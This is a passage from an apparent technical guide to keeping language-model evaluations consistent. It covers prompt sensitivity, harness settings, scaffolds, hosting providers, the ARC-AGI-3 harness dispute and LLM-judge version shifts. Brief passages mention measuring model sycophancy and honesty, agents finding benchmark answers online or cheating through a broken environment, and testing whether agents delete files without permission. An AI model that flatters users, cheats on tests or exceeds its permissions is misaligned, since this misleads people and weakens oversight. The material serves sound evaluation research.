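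These numbers don't apply directly to a lab comparing its latest models. All three models are small, and the main experiment ran them in a compressed 4-bit format. The ranking was the same in 17 of 18 cases checked at higher precision, so compression is probably not the main cause. Size may matter more, because with larger models from the Qwen and Yi families (32 and 34 billion parameters), the range of scores over a few configurations shrank to almost nothing on ToxiGen, XSTest and CrowS-Pairs. The range stayed wide on TruthfulQA and BBQ, and Qwen's range on TruthfulQA grew from 49 to 63 points. The flip rate also doesn't account for margins, so a lead of one question counts as much as a lead of 20 points. And the configurations were hand-picked, so 0.479 doesn't estimate how often real evaluators would disagree.

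### The same benchmark in three packages

Li, Fan and Zhuang also ran Qwen-2.5-7B through three popular evaluation packages with the same stated settings: no worked examples, no random sampling and 300 questions. The scores are in percent.

| | lm-evaluation-harness | HELM | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 46.0 | 61.7 | 67.7 |
| BBQ | not included | 91.0 | 68.3 |

The gaps are 21.7 and 22.7 points. On TruthfulQA, lm-evaluation-harness compares the probabilities of the full answers, while Inspect shows the model lettered options and compares the probabilities of the letters. HELM ranks the answers in its own combined format. The packages also format the chat differently, and each drew its own sample of questions, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the gap comes from the prompt.

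The description "TruthfulQA, no examples, no sampling" does not identify a protocol, so a team has to record the package and its version, and shouldn't compare its score with one from another package. Evaluators had known for some time that results were hard to reproduce. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) discusses the problem, and lm-evaluation-harness is one of the tools meant to address it.

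### Are newer models less sensitive?

Recent reasoning models seem less sensitive to prompts on simple question sets. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures (a setting for how randomly the model picks words) with OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond. Average scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent, but with only 198 questions, the differences were not statistically significant. Repeated runs of the same setup varied about as much. Epoch AI concludes that prompts usually have a small effect on reasoning models' scores on benchmarks like this one, and a larger effect when models act as agents.

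*Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (2025) supports the same conclusion. On a set of mathematics problems, its index of how much outputs fluctuate was 0.65 for Llama 2 7B, 0.38 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.15 for a Llama model trained to reason and 0.10 for Qwen3 8B. Accuracy rose from 12 to 77 percent across the same four models. This may explain some of the stability, since fewer of a model's answers are borderline between right and wrong when the problems are easy for it.

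*Brittlebench* is the main evidence on the other side. The most harmful word-level change, such as adding typos, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points across six multiple-choice benchmarks, GPT-5's by 9.3, and the open models' by 7.1 to 9.4. But a frozen template doesn't contain typos, so paraphrasing is a better guide to what happens when an evaluator rewords a prompt. The worst paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's average score by only 0.4 points, and GPT-5's by 5.7. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which may have made it more sensitive to these changes. Asking Claude to reason step by step only reduced its average loss under word-level changes from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

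Tests of misalignment need their own checks for the effects of wording, because phrasing may affect how honest or flattering a model is even when it doesn't affect what the model knows. In a small experiment in 2026, 14 models answered seven prompts, reworded in 26 ways, that tested honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The effects had no consistent direction across models or tests. On the sycophancy test, however, rewording changed nearly every model's score by more than repeating the original prompt did, and answers were consistently more sycophantic when the situation was framed as hypothetical. Each test had only two or three original prompts, so the experiment shows that wording can matter but not how much it usually does.

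### One prompt or many

The statistical argument against a single prompt is that a longer test can't fix it. The variance of a model's average score over m items is

v/m + (1 − 1/m)c

where v is the average variance of one item's result and c is the average covariance between two items. Covariance measures how far items go right or wrong together. A prompt that confuses a model tends to lower its score on many items at once, which makes c positive. Adding items shrinks the first term, but the second stays close to c however long the test is.

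Li, Wu and colleagues reduce c by drawing a new combination of template, worked examples, option labels and format for every item. A prompt that suits one model then affects only a few items, and the effects tend to cancel. On HellaSwag, the average correlation between items fell from 0.46 to 0.12. Their method needed about 3 runs to bring the standard deviation of the average down to 2 points, versus about 6.5 for the older method of changing one factor between runs. Part of this saving comes from varying several factors at once rather than from drawing a new prompt for each item. They treat the factors as independent, which they acknowledge may be wrong.

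An earlier method estimates how a model would score under each of many prompts. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced PromptEval, which runs each template on only a small share of the items and predicts the missing results. In its simplest form, the probability that a model answers item j correctly with template i is

P = σ(θ_i − β_j)

Here σ is the same function as in Land and Bikel's formula and β is again the item's difficulty, but θ is now how well the template works for this model. Because the item difficulties are the same for every template, a few answers per template are enough to estimate θ. For 100 templates on MMLU, the method gave accurate estimates with about as much compute as two ordinary runs. An evaluator can then report the median score across templates, or the 5th percentile to represent users who write poor prompts.

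The same work gives some support for the view that a broad benchmark with a clear winner may not need many prompts, or even more than one. Maia Polo and colleagues tested 15 open models with those 100 templates. Within a single MMLU subject, the best and worst templates typically differed by around 10 points. Averaged over all 57 subjects, the spread was fairly small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template.

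A single prompt also takes little compute and is easy to check. It can even be the right choice, for example when a company will deploy the model with one fixed system message. Checkpoints from the same training run probably do well with similar prompts, so more of the bias should cancel when comparing them than when comparing models from different developers.

*SEAM* (2024), a benchmark for multi-document tasks, samples the wording of its instructions by design. If an evaluator samples new wording for each model, the differences in wording can make scores drift across repeated comparisons.

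The two positions are compatible if the sampling happens only once. A team draws a set of prompts at random, gives each one a weight, freezes both the prompts and the weights, and runs every candidate on the same set. It reports the weighted average together with the spread. Take four templates:

| | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
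| Candidate A | 72 | 70 | 75 | 66 | 71.4 |
| Candidate B | 73 | 74 | 70 | 71 | 72.5 |

B is ahead by 1.1 points on average and wins on three of the four templates. A team that had frozen T3 alone would have picked A by 5 points, with no sign that anything was wrong. The weights can also change which model wins. With weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, A would lead by 72.5 to 71.5, so changing the weights between rounds is drift, just as changing the mix of questions is. If the team knows how its users write, it can base the weights on that. Otherwise, equal weights are the easiest to defend.

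Running 20 templates on 1,000 items takes 20,000 answers per candidate. The team can instead assign each item one of the 20 templates at random, save the assignment and reuse it for every candidate. This takes 1,000 answers per candidate, the same as a single prompt, and still keeps any one template from determining the result. But each template then covers only about 50 items, so the team learns little about how much scores vary between templates unless it fits a model such as PromptEval's.

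### How many prompts, who picks them and when

*RELIABLEEVAL* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) offers a procedure for choosing the number of prompts. The team first decides how much error it will accept, for example 1 point with 90 percent confidence. It runs an inexpensive reference model on 100 prompts and treats the average score as the true value. It then draws many smaller sets of prompts from the 100 and finds the smallest set size at which the average falls within the accepted error of that value, at the chosen confidence. Lior and colleagues apply the same test to the variance so that the reported spread is also reliable.

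For the average alone, a standard approximation gives a quick idea of the answer:

n ≈ (1.64σ / e)²

where σ is the standard deviation across prompts and e is the acceptable error. With σ at 3 points, an error of 1 point requires about 24 prompts, and an error of 2 points about 6. For a choice between two candidates, σ should be the standard deviation of their difference, which is smaller if they tend to like the same prompts. Lior and colleagues found that the number needed varies with both the model and the benchmark, so a figure from somebody else's test is only a starting point.

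The people who pick the prompts should not be the people who trained the candidate. They can start from the benchmark's original template and the formats that real users see, and have a language model write variations. Someone then has to check the variations, because a bad paraphrase can change the task, and the resulting change in scores would look like prompt sensitivity. In *State of What Art?* (2024), human checkers accepted 90 percent of the automatic paraphrases for one benchmark and 84 percent for another.

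The team should fix the set of prompts before it scores any candidate. Li, Fan and Zhuang saved a list of allowed configurations under version control with a digital fingerprint, so that anyone can detect a later edit. They acknowledge, however, that they chose which results to highlight after seeing them. A developer picking a model should also decide in advance which results will count, including whether the decision will rest on the average score across prompts or the score on the worst prompt.

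Software can alter a prompt on its way to the model, so locking the template file is not quite enough. In an earlier version of *SafetyRepro*, the code cut the end off prompts that were too long, so some models received several worked examples but not the question. After the team fixed this and seven other bugs, one score changed by 51 points. Saving the exact text sent to the model for each item would let a reviewer spot such an error in minutes.

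A developer may still tune the prompts to a favoured candidate, even without intending to cheat, because engineers naturally adjust a prompt until their own model does well. Suppose a model's scores across 20 prompts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the 20 will, on average, be 5.6 points above the mean. If the new model gets its best prompt and the older model gets an ordinary one, the new model gains that much without being any better. Some of the gain may be luck in the test run. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) is about how such noise changes which prompts appear best.

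The simplest defence is to use the same locked set of prompts for every candidate, with no individual changes. But a team that wants to find the limits of what a model can do, such as whether it could help with a cyberattack, has good reason to look for the best prompt for each model. It can fix the search procedure instead of the prompts. Every candidate, including the model it would replace, gets the same number of attempts on a separate set of practice items, and only each candidate's best prompt is used in the real test.

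Developers can also tune the model to the prompts by training it on questions in the benchmark's format. Evaluators can check for this by keeping some templates secret. If a new candidate beats the old model by 6 points on the templates its developers knew but by only 1 point on the secret ones, most of its 6-point lead probably comes from familiarity with the format.

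## Fixing tools, budgets, serving and answer extraction

A team can send the same prompts to the same model twice and get different scores, because the score also depends on how the model's words are sampled, how much it may write, which servers run it, which tools it can use, and how the scoring code finds the answer in its output. Two pieces of software, the harness and the scaffold, control most of these settings. A harness sends items to a model, collects its answers and scores them. A scaffold lets a model act as an agent by giving it instructions and tools, such as a code editor, and running it in a loop until it finishes the task.

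In their cybersecurity audit, Berriche and colleagues used 48,662 questions to measure how much such settings can matter. They tested ten models, from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to small models trained for cybersecurity. They also checked eight benchmarks for 15 kinds of fault, which they call failure modes, and found two to eight of these in each. The table gives some of the largest effects, with scores in percent.

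| Change | Benchmark | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a stop sequence and raise the output limit | RedSage-Bench | Qwen3.6 | 0.0 | 85.9 |
| Raise the output limit from 5 to 16 tokens | SecEval | GPT-5.4 | 0.3 | 81.4 |
| Sample words at random instead of always taking the likeliest | CyberMetric | Primus-Merged | 17.2 | 57.2 |
| Accept an answer that starts with the right letter | RedSage-Bench | Primus-Merged | 0.3 | 80.0 |
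| Count unreadable answers as wrong instead of dropping them | CTI-Bench (one task) | Gemma-4 | 100.0 | 0.2 |

Most models barely noticed most of these changes. Random sampling, for example, moved eight of the ten models by 3 points or less.

### How one stop sequence removed every answer

RedSage-Bench has 30,000 multiple-choice questions, and its official settings end the output at the first newline. With Qwen3.6, this happened:

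1. The harness sent a question and told the server to stop at a newline.
2. Qwen3.6 is a reasoning model, so it began by writing out its thinking, and this opening text contained a newline.
3. The server stopped there, before the model had written an answer, and returned an empty output.
4. The extraction rule found no letter, and the item scored 0.

The same thing happened on every question, so the model scored 0.0 percent. Berriche and colleagues let the model finish its output, raised the output limit from 100 tokens to 2,048, and deleted the reasoning before looking for the answer. The score rose to 85.9 percent. They made these changes together, so the stop sequence may not account for all 85.9 points. Even without the stop sequence, the 100-token limit would probably have cut the model off before it answered.

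Freezing the settings would not have helped here, because the harness would have reported 0.0 percent every time. Testing a model that answers immediately would not have revealed the problem.

SecEval allows five tokens of output, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 rejects any limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests failed. The harness saved the error messages as if they were answers. The extraction rule found a few stray letters in them that happened to match gold answers, which gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3 percent.

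### Rescoring and regeneration

The last two rows of the table come from rescoring saved outputs. The first three required regeneration, which means running the model again.

Gemma-4's row shows the limits of rescoring. On a task that matched descriptions of software vulnerabilities to types of weakness, the scoring code could parse only two of the model's 1,000 answers, both correct. The original rule dropped the other 998 and reported 100 percent, while counting them as wrong gives 0.2 percent. Neither is a good measure of the model's ability, since it scored 70.9 percent once the standardized harness had recovered its answers. Rescoring can't recover an answer that the model never wrote, so when it changes a score by a very large amount, that is often a reason to regenerate the answers.

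A regeneration test measures the effect of the setting together with ordinary variation between runs. When Primus-Merged went from 17.2 to 57.2 percent on 500 questions, 274 answers changed between right and wrong. The score rose by 200 questions, so 237 answers must have become right and 37 wrong. Some of those might also have changed in a second run with the old setting, but Berriche and colleagues did not repeat runs. A 40-point rise is far too big to be noise, but the 2- and 3-point shifts of other models in the same test might be. A team should run the old setting twice to see how much scores vary without any change. If those two runs differ by 2 points, a 3-point change under the new setting is weak evidence that the setting had an effect.

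Switching off random sampling reduces this variation but doesn't guarantee identical outputs. A company that hosts a model can also change it without renaming it, so a team should record the date and time of each run.

Together, these faults were enough to change the rankings. When the audit switched to one standardized harness, every one of the ten models except GPT-5.4 moved three or more ranks on at least one benchmark. Gemma-4 rose at least three places on every benchmark, probably because the original settings had lost so many of its answers. On the 100-question MMLU-CS test, the four specialized cybersecurity models fell by three to seven places. The old and new rankings on that test had a correlation of −0.47, so models that had ranked high tended to rank low under the new harness. Each shift of three or more ranks kept its direction in at least 97.7 percent of 5,000 random resamplings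 of the questions, so the choice of questions does not explain these shifts.

The standardized harness scores written answers instead of comparing option probabilities, and this choice can reverse a ranking. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 45.7 percent with written answers and 86.6 percent with probabilities, while Qwen3.6 scored 85.9 and 59.2 percent. The harness doesn't establish which ranking is correct, and Berriche and colleagues consider both methods defensible. A team therefore has to choose one method before it sees the results and use it throughout.

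A team can't always copy these settings from the benchmark's documentation. The audit examined nine settings for each of eight benchmarks, 72 in all. The documentation left 36 of them undefined and contradicted the released code on another 8. None of the benchmarks had documented stop sequences. A team needs to save the configuration that the software actually used, including every default.

### Scaffolds, tools and budgets

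Evaluating agents adds more settings to fix, including the scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model fixes bugs in real software projects, Epoch AI found that switching only the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Epoch AI considers the scaffold the most important choice in running such a benchmark, especially for weaker models. A change of that size could easily exceed the difference between two successive models.

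Fixing a scaffold means fixing its version, instructions, list of tools and the way it handles a long history. An agent with web search may find the test's answers online, so evaluators block sites that carry them. New copies keep appearing, so evaluators have to update the list of blocked sites. Each update slightly changes the protocol, and the team should record it.

Budgets limit how long an agent can keep trying. A token or step limit is the same wherever the model runs, but how much an agent can do within a time limit also depends on the server's speed. Suppose a task takes 40 calls to the model and the limit is 15 minutes. At 20 seconds per call, the agent finishes in 13 minutes and 20 seconds. If the server is busy and each call takes 25 seconds, the agent needs 16 minutes and 40 seconds, and fails. When comparing models, it is safer to limit tokens or steps and set the time limit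 high enough that agents rarely reach it. If speed matters to users, the team can report it separately.

Spending caps also have to apply to every candidate, because if a cap stops one model and not another, part of the difference between their scores comes from the difference in spending. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a series of reasoning benchmarks, has a testing policy that caps each run at $10,000. But its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists 12 runs, which cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each.

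### Providers and machines

Many providers host the same open model, and evaluators often use one of them instead of running the model themselves. Epoch AI tested several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, keeping everything else constant and averaging four runs. Scores differed between providers for every model. Some providers refused requests because of rate limits. Others returned empty or shortened answers, or allowed less output than they advertised. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one route to the model dropped the reasoning effort setting, so low, medium and high performed the same.

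Providers' errors affected new models such as GLM-4.6 more than established ones such as Qwen3, and fixes usually come some time after release. This biases comparisons against new models, since evaluators want to test them in their first days, when bugs are most common.

In this experiment, Epoch AI wanted to measure the providers, so it retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. For its published model scores, it normally reruns failed requests until no errors remain. This policy is better for comparing models, as long as the team retries only technical failures. Rerunning wrong answers would give the model extra attempts.

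Scores can also depend on the programming interface (API) used to reach the model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports gains of up to 3 points on SWE-bench Verified from its newer API. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own API and the standard one. Both developers are reporting on their own products, but such differences are plausible because an older API may not pass a model's earlier reasoning back to it, so the model has to start over at each step.

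There is less evidence on computing infrastructure. Epoch AI judges that the machine or container an agent works in usually has little effect unless something in it is broken or lets the agent cheat. It says that splitting a model across processors in different ways has a measurable but small effect, and gives no figures for either effect. Infrastructure trouble limited OpenAI to 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models. If a model solved 70 percent of those 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8 to 71.4 percent, depending on how it would have done on the missing 23. Two teams that lost different problems could not compare scores within that range.

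A team that moves to new machines can measure the effect by running one saved model twice on the old machines and twice on the new ones. The record should include memory limits, processor speed and the number of agents running at once, because any of these can make a correct program crash or run out of time.

### Identical settings or the best settings

Identical settings for every model can be unfair, because a model may need different settings to perform at its best. Tuning the settings for each model avoids this, but the score then also reflects how much work went into the tuning.

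ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions, became the centre of this dispute in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on it in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this low score to the official harness. After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves.

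OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and summarizing old history (which it calls compaction) instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI argues that evaluators should use these settings because its products use them.

ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, The Decoder reports. Part of the dispute was whether the older-style interface ARC Prize used lacked features that Anthropic's interface already had. If it did, the same harness settings gave the two companies' models different amounts of memory.

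ARC Prize now reports two kinds of result and labels them. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed, such as retained reasoning and compaction. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, ARC Prize published scores at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks:

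| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45 points on the Standard harness and by about 3 on the adapter. Testing on only one of them would give a misleading idea of how much reasoning effort matters. The scores come from single runs, so the surprising result that scores are higher with no reasoning than with low reasoning may be partly due to chance.

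OpenAI promoted the model with the 99.9 percent score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the same model scored 62.7 percent on the benchmark's own Standard harness. The objection is fair, but the headline goes too far. The promoted score is 92.1 points above GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. If the Standard harness stayed the same between July and September, 54.9 of those points came from the better model and 37.2 from the change of harness.

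ARC Prize's *Results* table lists a score of 100 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the model scored 70.3 percent, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup, while the ARC Prize table lists 97.72 percent, presumably with an adapter.

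| | Standard | Adapted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 97.7 |

Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead by about 9 points on one setup and behind by about 2 on the other. The 2-point gap means little because ARC Prize doesn't average over several runs and both models are close to the maximum. Scores on the standard setup are still low enough to distinguish strong models.

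The two columns measure different things, so neither is the true score. The standard column measures how well a model plays when it has to keep its own notes in a minimal environment that is the same for every model, while the adapted column measures how well it plays with the memory system its developer built for it. OpenAI is right that 70.3 percent understates what its customers can get from the model. But the 100 percent score is for the model and memory system together, and a company that builds its agents on a different memory system shouldn't expect the same result.

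### Which release decisions need which settings

A developer choosing among checkpoints from one training run should evaluate them all with identical settings. The checkpoints probably need similar scaffolds, and tuning the scaffold for each one would add noise to differences that are often small. A trend chart also needs identical settings, in a setup simple enough for the team to keep running for years.

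A team deciding whether to replace the model in a product should test the old model with its current settings and the new model with the settings it will have after release, because customers will get the model and settings together. If the new combination does better, running both models again with shared settings shows how much of the gain came from the model. Tests of how an agent behaves, such as whether it deletes files without permission, also need the scaffold that users will run, because its tools determine what the agent can do.

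A team needs to test a model with the best settings it can find before concluding that the model is too weak to be dangerous. Suppose ARC-AGI-3 measured a dangerous skill, and a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that scored 20 percent or more on the public games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent with the official harness and 38.3 percent with two settings changed, so only the second result would have triggered the safeguards. Anyone who wanted to misuse the model could change those settings too.

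For such tests, the team can give each model the same tuning effort, as with the search for the best prompt, and report how many configurations it tried. This is only roughly fair, because a developer's engineers know their own model and will get more out of 20 attempts than an outsider would. An outside evaluator can narrow the gap by asking the developer for its recommended settings. It can also allow only features that every customer can use, which excludes software written to raise scores on one benchmark.

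### Checking the setup before a run

Most of the faults described in this section are easy to find if someone checks for them before the full run. A useful check has three parts.

The team begins by reproducing a known score. In *dQwen3.5*, Xue, Rout and colleagues (2026) did this for a harness they had built to test diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words in any order instead of writing from left to right. They compared their scores for four earlier models with 18 published results. The median gap was about 2 points, but two gaps were around 13. One of these was for Dream-Coder-7B, which had a published score of 75.9 on the coding test MBPP but scored 62.4 in their harness. The published score came from a 378-problem version of the test, while theirs came from a 500-problem version. Finding a cause like this matters more than closing the gap. Xue and colleagues kept their own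 settings because they wanted one setup for every model.

A match with reported scores offers only limited reassurance. Epoch AI compared the reported GPQA-Diamond scores of eight leading models with its own runs and found no significant differences. The largest gap was 2.8 points, for Llama 4 Maverick. But Epoch AI's scores had standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, so a typical gap had to exceed about 5 points to be significant. A fault that lowers a model's score by 3 points could go undetected.

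Next, the team runs each candidate on a small sample and counts empty outputs, outputs that hit the length limit, answers the extraction rule can't read, and server errors. It needs separate counts for each model. On CyberMetric, Berriche and colleagues found that a confusing placeholder in the prompt led one model, Foundation-Sec, to return nothing on 490 of 500 questions. Without a count of the empty outputs, its score of 1 percent could be mistaken for a lack of knowledge.

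The counts also show how far a score could move. Suppose candidate A scores 78 percent with 1 percent of its answers unreadable, and candidate B scores 74 percent with 9 percent unreadable. If the harness counts unreadable answers as wrong, B's score could be as high as 83 percent with a better extraction rule. The team can't yet say which model is better, and should read some of B's failed outputs. If they contain clear answers in an unexpected format, the team should fix the rule for every model. If B's answers will go to software that requires the exact format, those failures should count.

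The last part is a control, in which the team reruns one earlier model with today's setup and compares the results with its saved ones, item by item. An open model whose weights the team has stored is the best choice, because a hosted model may have changed. If the control's new score differs from its saved score by more than ordinary repeat runs differ from each other, something in the protocol has changed, and the team should hold back the new candidates' scores until it finds the cause.

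The control can't catch a fault that affects only new kinds of model. RedSage-Bench's newline stop harmed just one of the ten models in the audit, Qwen3.6, so a control chosen from the other nine would have matched its old score. Counting Qwen3.6's empty outputs would have exposed the problem within the first few questions.

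## Keeping the scorer constant when it is a language model

An extraction rule is ordinary code, so a team can save it and get the same result years later. But code can't score an essay, a research plan or a reply to an upset customer, so developers often have another language model score them. This model, called an LLM judge, has its own prompt, sampling settings, output limit and server, and any of these can drift just as the candidate's can.

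### What a judge does and how it can change

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines a judge as a function:

ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the output to be scored, and C is everything else the judge receives, such as the question, a reference answer and the rubric (the written scoring instructions). The verdict ŷ can be a rating, a yes or no, or a choice between two answers.

J changes when a team moves to a newer judge model, and the provider of a hosted judge can also change it without notice. C changes when somebody edits the rubric. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, told a Gemini judge to keep the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower mark when in doubt. The judge's average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by up to 0.15 for chatbot answers and up to 0.23 for summaries. Even an edit meant to remove a bias can cause problems. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) examines instructions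 to ignore citations and warns that strict versions can produce ties between answers that differ in quality.

J and C can also stay the same while x changes. A new model may write in a way the judge handles badly, so the judge agrees with people less than it used to. This makes the comparison between old and new models less reliable, even though no part of the protocol has drifted.

Judges are also noisy. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), an unchanged judge gave a different verdict on 16.2 percent of repeated items, even with random sampling turned off. As with any other setting, a team should run the old judge twice before attributing a difference to a new one.

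The choice of judge hardly matters when the judge only has to compare a short answer with a known correct one. Berriche and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade the saved outputs of nine models, which GPT-5.4 had already graded. The two judges agreed on 99.6 percent of verdicts, and no model's score moved by more than 0.22 points. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a test of web-browsing agents, tried three replacement judges on 3,384 short answers, and accuracy changed by at most 0.8 points.

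On the open-ended workplace tasks of *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), stronger judges generally gave lower scores than weaker ones, so a leaderboard can't mix scores from different judges. Capable judges put the same systems near the top and bottom, but their rankings varied more in the middle.

### Three ways a new judge can differ

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied what happens when a team replaces a judge with the next version from the same family. They write a judge's score for an object x as

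s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

The list z(x) holds the judge's assessments of x on separate criteria, such as soundness, evidence and novelty. The weights w set how much each criterion counts, the offset b makes the judge harsher or more lenient overall, and g converts the result to a score on the rating scale. A new version of the judge can change b, w or g, and each change has a different remedy. The table shows how such changes could affect four answers.

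| | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| New judge, moved origin (b) | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| New judge, changed order (w) | 7 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| New judge, lost resolution (g) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the new judge has only shifted every score by the same amount, the order stays the same and the team can calibrate, in this example by adding 1 to every old score. If the order has changed, no conversion that preserves the old ranking can reproduce the new scores, because it would have to raise A from 4 to 7 and lower D from 8 to 5. The team then has to rescore the old outputs with the new judge or keep the old judge. If the new judge has lost resolution, its scores contain almost no information, and the team should withhold that judge.

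Of the three judges, the average changes only for the one whose scores all shifted by the same amount, which is the easiest fault to repair. A team that checked only the average would reject that judge and accept the other two.

### What happened to Qwen, Gemma and Mistral

Zhang and Yang tested replacing open judge models with newer versions in three cases: Qwen 3.5 to 3.6, Gemma 3 to 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2. The judges scored a fixed set of 348 research proposals based on machine learning conference submissions, for which human reviewers had rated soundness and identified flaws. Zhang and Yang fixed the prompts, settings and analysis code for each of the study's six stages before any judge produced output for that stage.

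The table gives the main results. Separation is the gap between the average scores of sound and flawed proposals, in standard deviations, so higher is better. Kendall's tau measures how closely the old and new judges' rankings agree, and turnover is the share of the old judge's top 30 percent that the new judge left out.

| | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average score (standard deviations) | +0.33 | −0.11 | +0.45 |
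| Separation, old → new | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Turnover in the top 30 percent | 37% | 39% | 59% |
| Pairs tied under the new judge | 18% | 26% | 86% |

The newer Qwen and Mistral judges were both more lenient than their earlier versions, although many people expect newer judges to be harsher. Zhang and Yang classify Qwen's change mainly as a shift in the zero point of its scale, since its scores rose for weak, middling and strong proposals alike.

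Two versions of a judge can give nearly the same average score but score individual proposals differently. Gemma's average barely changed between versions, and the confidence interval for the change includes zero. But the new version scored the weakest third of proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower, the middle third 0.20 higher and the strongest third 0.43 higher, and these changes nearly cancelled in the average. For both Gemma and Qwen, a straight-line conversion fitted to the whole pool removed less than 8 percent of the variation in how far individual proposals' scores moved.

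The new Mistral gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a different explanation for each one, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. It failed when it turned its assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored some of the spread in the scores, but changing the sampling temperature did not. On code reviews, the same model became much more lenient but still told good code from bad. Whether a judge works can therefore depend on the prompt and the subject.

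The 59 percent turnover for Mistral should be read with caution because most proposals had the same score. The top 30 percent of 300 proposals is 90 places, but only about 20 proposals had a score other than the most common one. The tie-breaking rule therefore decided which proposals filled at least 70 of the places. The old Mistral was also inconsistent: when it scored the pool twice, 38 percent of its top group changed. In a follow-up with repeated scoring, replacing the judge added the most turnover beyond ordinary noise for Gemma, at 35 percentage points, compared with 14 for Mistral and 12 for Qwen.

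A new judge might score differently just because it knows more about the subject. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave the Qwen and Gemma judges identical facts about each proposal. This narrowed the gap between versions by 0.06 standard deviations on average, and the data rule out an effect of 0.14 or more. Irrelevant facts narrowed the gap at least as much as relevant ones, so the format of the added text probably mattered more than its content. But the relevant facts covered only about 5 percent of the flaws that reviewers had found, so an expert's notes might have a larger effect.

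### An audit before the replacement

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge on about 200 calls before it scores anything that matters. The test uses a judge anchor set, a collection of items kept unchanged so that a change in the judge will show. (Don-Yehiya and colleagues used "anchor" for something else, a baseline model.) Theirs has 48 proposals: 12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary. Both judges score them more than once, and the team asks three questions in order:

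1. Has the judge lost resolution? If more than half of the scores are the same value, or if separation is below 0.30, the team withholds the new judge.
2. Has the order changed? If tau between the two versions is lower than tau between repeat runs of either version alone, the team rescores everything or keeps the old judge.
3. Has the origin moved? If the judges disagree on more than 10 percent of accept-or-reject decisions, the team calibrates.

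Zhang and Yang settled on these thresholds after seeing much of their data, so they tested them on two new pairs of judges. On the anchors, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations harsher than GPT-5.4, and the two disagreed on 12.5 percent of decisions. The more capable of two DeepSeek judges was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than the other. Zhang and Yang concluded that both pairs needed calibration.

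That conclusion seems to leave out the second question for the GPT pair. Tau between the versions was 0.85 on the anchors, below the 0.89 and 0.92 for repeat runs of each version, so the written rule requires rescoring. Qwen also fails the second question, although Zhang and Yang describe its change as mostly a moved origin. The classes overlap in practice. Calibration can correct a pass mark but can't change which candidates rank highest, so what to do depends on how the team uses the scores.

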